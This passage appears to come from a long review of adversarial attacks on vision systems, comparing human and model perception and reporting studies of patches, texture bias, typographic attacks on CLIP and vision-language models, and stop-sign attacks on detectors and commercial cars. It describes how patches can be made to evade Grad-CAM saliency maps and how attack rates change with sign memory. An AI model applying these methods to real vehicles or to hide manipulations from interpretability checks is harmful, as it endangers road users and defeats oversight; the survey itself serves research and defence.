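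Eye-tracking data may help models detect some physical deceptions. *VISER* (2026) describes fake-iris detectors trained on cleaned-up eye-tracking maps and reports the best performance so far on types of fakes absent from the training data.

### Whether a sticker would draw the eye

The most direct test of Kotyan's claim would track people's eye movements as they look at photographs containing adversarial patches. Published experiments come close, but each leaves out something important.

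*Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) used a computer model of human gaze instead of an eye tracker. The model highlighted patches made by earlier methods, including those of Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues, which suggests that people would notice them at first glance. But a model that responds to bright colours and sharp edges may overestimate how much a patch draws people's attention, since viewers in Murlidaran and Eckstein's experiment looked more at what mattered to the scene than at what stood out.

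In *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 25 people and tested how covering parts of a picture affected their ability to classify it under time pressure. They then used the gaze data to design attacks, some of which inserted a piece of a second picture. These were invariance-based attacks, which change what a picture shows to people while the model's answer stays the same. A toaster sticker does the reverse, so the experiment provides little evidence about where people would look in a picture that contains one.

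A warning could change where people look. In *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (2026), participants either watched videos normally or judged whether AI had made them. When they were judging this, they searched for anomalies and paid less attention to the events. A guard who expected adversarial stickers might likewise look at the sticker before the object.

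A person can stare at the toaster sticker and still recognise the banana next to it as a separate object. The main difference between people and models may therefore be how they weigh the sticker against the banana. In a classifier that adds up evidence for each label, a very strong signal from the sticker can override the evidence for the banana.

### When a saliency map misses the patch

Saliency maps support Kotyan's claim about machines, at least for ordinary patches. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) put a patch in the top left corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, covering 8.2% of the picture. They made a separate patch for each picture to get VGG19, a convolutional network, to give it a randomly chosen wrong label. On average, 76.3% of the heat in the Grad-CAM map for that label was on the patch.

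The researchers then made patches that would hide from Grad-CAM, by adding a second term to the attack's loss:

loss = loss for the target label + λ · heat on the patch

λ sets how much weight the attack gives to hiding the patch relative to getting the chosen label. With the hiding term, the share of heat on the patch fell to 6.8%, slightly less than an even map would put there. The patches produced the target label on 77.9% of pictures, down from almost 100%, so hiding made the attack harder. Untargeted patches lost almost none of their effect, although their share of the heat fell from 50.9% to 2.6%.

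The patch was the only change to the picture, so it must have caused the error, even though Grad-CAM highlighted other areas. One possible reason is that a patch alters filter responses beyond its edges, and Grad-CAM highlights those areas. A patch can also contribute to the error by lowering the correct label's score, which a map for the wrong label doesn't show.

Patches designed to evade Grad-CAM also evaded a second method, which covers small areas of the picture and measures how the output changes. They even worked against a network specially trained to produce more accurate maps. *IAP* (2025) reports a nearly invisible patch that also keeps the highlighted region away from the altered area.

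A saliency map that does not highlight the altered area is therefore weak evidence that the area had no effect. This also applies to the warped bicycle in Xiao and colleagues' study, where the highlighted region moved away from most of the warping.

### Guessing the machine's wrong answer

People can often guess which label a model has given an adversarial picture. In eight experiments for *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), most participants had to guess the machine's label. One experiment used 22 of Karmon and colleagues' photographs, each with a small patch in the bottom right corner. A network had labelled one of these photographs, of a subway train, as a milk can. Participants chose between "milk can" and a random label from another picture, and saw five example photographs for each label.

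Most participants (87%) chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict, and the group as a whole did so on each of the 22 pictures. The 87% is the share of participants who beat chance, not the share of choices that matched the machine's label. In another experiment, with abstract patterns that networks had labelled as objects, 98% of participants beat chance, but they agreed with the machine on only 74% of choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

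Some of the patches look like tiny versions of the target object. The toaster sticker, for example, looks quite like a toaster. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier can't express this distinction because it has to choose the best label from its list. On this account, a person and a classifier may find the same resemblance in the sticker, but only the classifier has to choose between the labels "toaster" and "banana".

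Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute how much people and networks have in common. They found that agreement between the two was weak and varied widely across participants and images. The agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses, with people choosing from a short list of labels based on superficial features such as colour. For example, someone shown an orange blob with the labels "bagel" and "pinwheel" could pick "bagel" because bagels are a similar colour, without seeing a bagel in the picture.

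When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of pictures, labels and attack methods, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this problem by asking people to choose between a network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People favoured the network's first choice on 71% of the patterns, compared with 94% when the alternative was a random label. These results show that people can use visible clues to guess some wrong labels, but not that they would think of those labels unaided or use the same features as the network.

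### Faint changes can sway people too

Even noise designed to fool networks can influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made noise that would fool ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that imitated the blur at the edges of human vision. They then showed 38 people the altered pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns.

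In one test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane that the researchers had altered to look more like a dog to the networks. People chose the targeted answer more often than chance. In another test, which included the correct answer, people made more mistakes with the adversarial noise than with the same noise turned upside down. This suggests that the noise did more than make the pictures harder to see. With no time limit, people could generally still recognise the original object.

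A later study by Google DeepMind and others, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), found that adversarial noise influenced people even when they had no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each with different faint noise, and chose which looked more like a particular object, such as a cat, whether or not the photograph showed one. They tended to choose the version whose noise made networks favour "cat". The average bias in three experiments was only about 0.04 to 0.06, where zero would mean no influence, but it grew with the strength of the noise. The maximum change to a pixel ranged from 2 to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

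Veerabadran and colleagues explain this in terms of a main signal from the original object and a weaker one from the noise. Both people and networks respond to the weaker signal. Under ordinary conditions people still answer according to the main signal, but the weaker one can determine a network's answer. The experiments used faint noise, but a similar difference in how people and networks weigh the two signals could explain why a visible patch fools a network more easily than a person.

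Unequal test conditions can make such differences look larger or smaller than they are. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should separate what people and machines know from superficial limits on how well they can show it. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person views the picture through eyes with limited resolution. Blurring the networks' input, as Elsayed and colleagues did, reduces this difference. A network also chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually describe the picture freely. Giving people a list of labels reduces that difference.

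An insensitive test can also miss what people perceive. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) tested distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition system could recognize but listeners had been unable to transcribe. Yet listeners could distinguish the commands from the same recordings played backwards, complete common phrases, and solve simple sums. Similarly, asking someone to name the main object in a photograph can't show whether they also saw the toaster in the sticker.

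## Which cues do models use where people use shape?

Kotyan's phrase "the broken pattern" could mean several things. People mostly recognise an object by its shape, but an attack could exploit a model's use of some other cue. Researchers have tested three such cues: surface texture, small pieces of a picture, and written words.

### Elephant skin on a cat

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of a second. One result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave this picture a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant", and nearly all the rest went to "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

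The full test has 1,280 such pictures, drawn from 16 everyday categories. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on an icon for one of the categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. A viewer's shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the number of answers that match a picture's shape divided by the number that match either its shape or its texture. If a network labels 20 out of 100 pictures by shape and 60 by texture, and gives the other 20 unrelated labels, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%.

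Later researchers ran the same test on larger models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports the result for ViT-22B. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* They also tested CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions and which many vision-language models use to process images.

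| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Vision-language models | 53% to 74% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | about 60% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |

The preference for texture depends heavily on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to almost every distortion they tried, except blur. Language can also shift the preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that training with language moved vision models towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues reworded the question given to an already trained model and changed its shape bias to as little as 49% or as much as 72%.

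### Doubts about the texture test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three objections to the test. First, the "texture" in these pictures also carries colour and fragments of outline, so an answer that matches it may not depend on texture. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours it in any network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. Third, people clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

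There is some evidence for the objection about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with the texture removed from the background. This raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted pictures would have, without any change to the networks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a ratio does not show how well a model uses either cue. A model that gets the shape right on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. So people may have chosen the shape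 so often partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered each in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them disrupts its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as a wheel or an ear. Smoothing a picture removes fine surface detail but keeps most edges, and converting it to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw two versions of the same picture. The table gives the share of each viewer's original accuracy that remained.

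| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Breaking up local shape impaired recognition by far the most, in both people and networks. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. CLIP's results were close to people's on every alteration.

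The table's comparison is uneven because the two cues were not suppressed equally. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy more. Even so, smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by about 2%, so this network still depended on texture more than people did. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images also relied on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs.

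Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from pictures that show only a shape or only a texture. They scored each model by how high the correct label ranked among all its possible labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the original, where 0.5 means no preference. More accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to use both shape and texture better.

These results weaken the claim that networks ordinarily recognise objects by texture. They matter less for attacks, because an attacker creates a conflict between cues. Burgert and colleagues point out that when cues conflict, a model may use one because it is more salient, even if the model relies on another in normal pictures. The elephant-skin cat still shows that a strong surface pattern can override an intact outline.

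### Small pieces without their arrangement

Small pieces of an image can show both texture and local shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images using only such pieces. They modified ResNet-50 so that each position in its final grid depended on a square of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores every square for every label and averages the scores, regardless of where the squares are. Five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle would.

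Geirhos and colleagues trained some BagNets on ordinary ImageNet pictures and others on repainted ones, then tested each network on new pictures of the same kind. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3% | 29.3% |
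| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel squares, each less than 0.2% of the picture, still includes the right label in its top five guesses 70% of the time. Training on ImageNet therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn how the parts of an object fit together. On repainted pictures, the small squares lose most of their usefulness, and the network has to use larger structures.

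Because a BagNet's scores are averages, Brendel and Bethge could trace each answer to particular squares of the image. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognised book jackets mainly by the text on them, and so confused them with websites and printed T-shirts. A photograph of a miniskirt contained prominent lettering, and both a BagNet and VGG-16 labelled it "book jacket".

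VGG-16 behaves much like a BagNet in other ways too. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that kept the local patterns but lost the overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. They also covered separate areas of a picture, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering the areas together equals the sum of the effects of covering each one, if the areas are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for areas more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

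Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test also suggests that ResNet-50 doesn't rely only on tiny squares, as a BagNet with 9-pixel squares does. The test shuffled a 6 × 6 grid of tiles, each about 37 pixels wide, so most 9-pixel squares would have stayed whole. The basic ResNet-50 still lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. It may have relied on larger pieces, or the new edges between tiles may have added misleading evidence, a side effect the researchers acknowledge.

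### Words in the picture

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined individual units inside CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$". CLIP had learned to connect words in a picture with the things they name, which gave the researchers a simple way to fool it.

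When OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP also labelled a poodle with dollar signs over it a piggy bank, and The Decoder describes another dog that was labelled a pizza because of the word "pizza". OpenAI compared the attack to the adversarial patch but noted that it required only pen and paper. Better-worded candidate captions made the attack much less effective.

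Four years later, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten words. The words still reduced the accuracy of leading vision-language models, especially those whose image-processing component was itself vulnerable. Models with larger language components were less affected. Words added on a computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so researchers can test a model without photographing real notes.

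Written words also influence people's answers. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, put the name of one object over a photograph of another and asked people and models which of 16 options best described the image. Counting only answers that matched either the word or the object, people chose the word 32.5% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B chose it more often (43.3%), while Qwen3.5-9B (12.0%) and Gemma-4-12B (6.6%) chose it much less often. The share of answers that matched the word varied widely with model size and version, from 3.5% to about 71% within the Qwen3.5 family.

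The question was neutral and the lettering nearly filled the picture, so choosing the word was a reasonable answer. Prompts that specified the object or the text almost removed the ambiguity. InternVL3.5-8B chose the object 98.4% of the time when asked about the object, up from 56.7%, and chose the text 98.7% of the time when asked about the text. A better prompt may therefore protect a model against a simple written label, though the test did not include a search for wording or lettering that would defeat the prompt. Words can also act as commands to a robot or vehicle, which is a different danger from misclassification.

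In the same study, the researchers ran a test closer to the question of shape by combining the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, and the four models reported in detail did so 42% to 60% of the time. Prompts shifted this preference only modestly. The researchers found that several cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the visual information that reaches the language part of the model, which limited what a prompt could change.

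### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models learn from features anyone can see, such as fur, fingers or handwriting, and also from patterns that mean nothing to people but help to predict the label. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, whether the model bases them on a tail or on some faint regularity in the pixels.

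Their definitions use a task with two classes, such as dogs (y = 1) and cats (y = −1). A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the rules allow:

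E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.6 with the label, and a fine pattern in the fur has 0.9. If faint noise can lower ear shape's agreement to 0.4 and the fur pattern's to −0.6, ear shape still points to the right animal, but the fur pattern now points to the wrong one. The fur pattern is a useful but non-robust feature, and ordinary training would favour it because it agrees more with the label when there is no noise.

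To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they added faint noise to a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
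|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Noise towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Noise towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network trained with every dog labelled "cat" should call real dogs cats if it learns from the visible animal. The network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the noise, so the noise must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

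In a companion experiment, the researchers altered the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network given ordinary training on these pictures had considerable resistance to attack. The researchers also suggest that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained separately on similar pictures pick up similar non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for ResNet-50.

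Other researchers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them similar to the squares a BagNet uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features. If they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Some adversarial examples may exploit no such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of model weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for causes of this kind.

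Their experiments used faint noise, but the definition of robustness applies to any set of allowed changes. If the attacker may completely repaint a small region, a tiny piece such as a few fingers becomes non-robust, because anyone can add it to a picture or cover it up. People can still see that piece clearly, so being visible to people does not make a feature robust when patches are allowed.

### Concepts that fill the space of images

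Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. All the pictures that a network confidently labels "cat" form a region in that space. The researchers estimate how many directions this region extends in, using the participation ratio:

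d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variation among the pictures in direction j. With two directions and equal variation in each, d is 2² / 2 = 2. If the variation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, d is 1.21 / 1.01, or about 1.2, because the pictures lie almost along a line.

Researchers sampled a network's "cat" region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. The region's estimated dimension was about 3,000 for an ordinary network. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10, or about 20 by another method. The sampled pictures still looked like noise to a person. CLIP gave similar results, even with a meaningless string of letters as the caption.

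Few points are far from a region that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional shape to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. On this account, a photograph of a dog is always close to something the network would confidently classify as a cat, so a small change in the right direction is enough to make the network misclassify it.

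If the hypothesis is right, networks with smaller regions should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, though a correlation cannot show which property causes the other. The most robust networks still had values of about 250. For their lowest-dimensional classes, some samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

The comparison with people measures human concepts by collections of natural photographs, but people accept far more images than those. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will also recognise it under any pattern of faint noise, and such noise can point in all 3,072 directions. A fairer measure of the human concept would include these noisy images and would probably give a much higher number. Networks would still differ from people in accepting noise-like samples that people reject.

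### Patches that reveal learned associations

A picture that looks like noise reveals little about what a model has learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made visible patches that people could interpret. They adjusted the internal values of an image generator instead of optimising each pixel separately, so the patch consisted of features the generator could draw, such as recognisable objects and surfaces.

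The researchers looked at the patches that produced a particular label, guessed which feature was responsible, and tested the guess by pasting an ordinary photograph of that feature into another picture. Suppose that patches made to produce the label "tench" repeatedly showed fingers on a green background. If a pasted photograph of a hand also made the network label the picture "tench", the association would be real. If it did not, the patch must have worked through some detail that the human description had missed. Some of the pasted photographs did cause the predicted errors, even though nobody had optimised their pixels.

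This turns an attack into a way to find faults before anyone exploits them. It works only if a person notices the right feature and the generator can draw it.

### Which visible attacks fit which explanation

The idea that models rely on small pieces of an image fits the adversarial patch best. A sticker can supply strong local evidence for "toaster" without forming part of a coherent scene. The idea also fits Karmon and colleagues' finding that "baseball" patches were much more successful than "volcano" ones. It does not explain how a patch in the corner hid distant objects from the detector DETR, an effect that depended on self-attention.

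Reliance on texture cannot explain why Chen and colleagues' plain white patches worked, since those patches relied on their outline. Burgert and colleagues' emphasis on local shape fits that result better. An overturned school bus also keeps its paint and surface, so a network that used only texture should still recognise it. But turning the bus also turns every wheel and window, and a network that had learned those parts only in upright positions could fail to recognise them.

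Typographic attacks need a model that has learned what words mean. The toaster sticker fooled ImageNet classifiers without any writing.

Ilyas and colleagues' features and Salvatore and colleagues' geometry were both meant to explain why faint noise fools models. These explanations may extend to warps of less than a pixel, which also change fine patterns, but neither group tested this. They are less convincing for the toaster sticker, because people can see the resemblance to a toaster too.

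## Do visible attacks work outside the laboratory?

Researchers use the word "success" for three different results. An attack may fool a model that receives an edited image file. It may fool a model through a camera, after the printed pattern has lost some of its colour and detail. Or it may change what a whole system does, such as making a car drive past a stop sign without stopping. Published success rates usually describe one of the first two results, and an attack can score well on both without changing how the car drives.

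### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018; first released in 2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs so that a classifier would label them "Speed Limit 45". One pattern was a poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded stop sign. The other two were sets of stickers on a real sign, one resembling graffiti and the other black-and-white abstract art.

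The main classifier recognised 17 kinds of American road sign. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. They also made art stickers designed to make a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, give the target label "Speed Limit 80". The table shows how often each classifier gave the target label.

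| Altered stop sign | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | not tested |
| Art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Art stickers, second classifier | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed only at 5 and 10 feet. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier gave the sign with the art stickers a probability of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop".

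In all these tests, the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so the classifier never had to find it. With looser, partly random crops, the art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. At least 90% of the labels were still wrong.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

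They argue that the cropping removed most of the difficulty. A tight crop, resized to 32 × 32 pixels, shows the sign at about the same size and in the same place wherever the camera was. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and its boxes are often off-centre. Researchers score a box by intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

A detection is scored by dividing the area shared by the detector's box and the box marking the object's true position by the total area the two boxes cover. A score of 0.5 often counts as correct. If the detector's box is the right size but a third of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share two-thirds of a box and together cover four-thirds, so the score is 0.5. A sticker pattern would have to keep working despite shifts of that size and changes in distance, angle and light.

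Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune. That changed within months, when three of them published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* in December 2017. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirms that the original stickers were not enough to fool a detector, and presents new ones that could make it miss a real stop sign or report one that was not there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with changes that a person would probably notice.

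### Tests on commercial cars

A sign that fools a research detector may not fool the one in a car, whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) mentions tests in which Tesla's Autopilot followed fake lane markings into oncoming traffic. But results from one car may not apply to others.

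Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four cars they used, only that they chose them from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

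The researchers chose three published methods of hiding signs that had transferred between models in physical tests, including the follow-up to Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack. They generated each attack using two public detectors, giving six versions for each kind of sign. They then drove the cars at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

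| Car | Stop sign: versions that worked | Speed limit: versions that worked | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | no such function | no |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3 | no such function | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | no such function | 0 of 6 | yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 2 succeeded (6.7%), compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The other two methods each had a version that hid the stop sign from C2 on all three attempts, though one of these methods had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. An attack's success rate on research models is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will work on a particular car.

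With only three attempts per combination, an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail every time in 5% of cases, so some of the 28 combinations that always failed may occasionally work. But 84 of the 90 attempts failed, which leaves little doubt that these attacks rarely worked on the cars tested. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

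Even the two successes changed only the dashboard display. The study did not test whether a car or its driver then failed to stop.

### How a remembered sign changes the odds

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it was hidden, until they had passed its position. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a missing object within about three seconds.

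Memory makes a real sign harder to hide, because a single clear detection during the approach is enough to store it. For the same reason, it makes a false sign easier to plant. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If fᵢ is the attack's success rate in stretch i, then over the whole approach:

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

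chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

An attack that succeeds half the time in each of five stretches of an approach would hide a sign on only 3% of approaches, because it must succeed in all five stretches. It would make a false one appear on 97%, because it needs to succeed in only one. Earlier studies averaged success over all video frames, which would give 50% for both.

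The researchers applied the hiding formula to printed stop signs filmed outdoors, using white-box attacks on research detectors. The follow-up to Eykholt and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 56.8%, but its estimated success rate over the whole approach to the sign was only 6.6%. The rates for the other two methods fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

Planting false signs worked much more often than hiding real ones. When the researchers transferred one method to six other detectors, it hid a stop sign on an estimated 12.4% of approaches and planted a false one on 64.2%. They did not try false signs on the four cars, so the 6.7% success rate applies only to hiding signs.

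The formulas treat the stretches as independent. But a patch that has just fooled a detector is probably more likely than average to fool it again a moment later, which would make hiding easier than the estimates suggest. Memory also can't explain the differences between the cars, because the one car without memory resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it.

### From missed signs to missed stops

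An earlier study with the same lead author tested whether attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a self-driving car fail to stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often each detector found them. They then fed those rates into a simulation of a self-driving car approaching at 25, 30 or 35 mph. None of the five attacks caused a stop-sign violation, although the most successful one had a 71.2% success rate against its detector.

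Distance accounts for much of that 71.2%. The figure averages results from nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest, the detector never found an unaltered stop sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would score 66%.

The simulated car also had a tracker, which keeps a record of each object and deletes the record only after the detector has missed the object in several frames in a row. At 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under one attack. If six misses were enough to delete the record and the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames would be less than one in a million. For an attack that hid the sign in 98% of frames, the chance would be 89%.

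The researchers then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that affect braking. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, with individual rates from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. The original attacks had therefore failed partly because their designers had not considered when a car needs to detect the sign.

Even before the redesign, a T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians caused collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs. After the redesign, the average rose to 82%. With the YOLOv3 detector, the original pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 80% of runs at 35 mph. The researchers added the pattern to their videos digitally, so the results do not reflect any effectiveness it would lose when printed on cloth.

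Some newer driving systems use a single model to plan a path directly from sensor data. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planners on a recorded drive. An adversarial patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. A patch of random texture left the collision rates unchanged, even though it scored 100% against one planner on the study's measure of attack success. The collision rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, so each increase may represent only two extra collisions.

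### Stripes that change an object's distance

An attack can also change how far away an object appears to be. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras placed side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which its position differs:

distance = focal length × gap between cameras / disparity

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart. A disparity of 12 pixels then means a distance of 10 metres. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may find equally good matches at 8 and 16 pixels, which would put the object 15 and 7.5 metres away, respectively.

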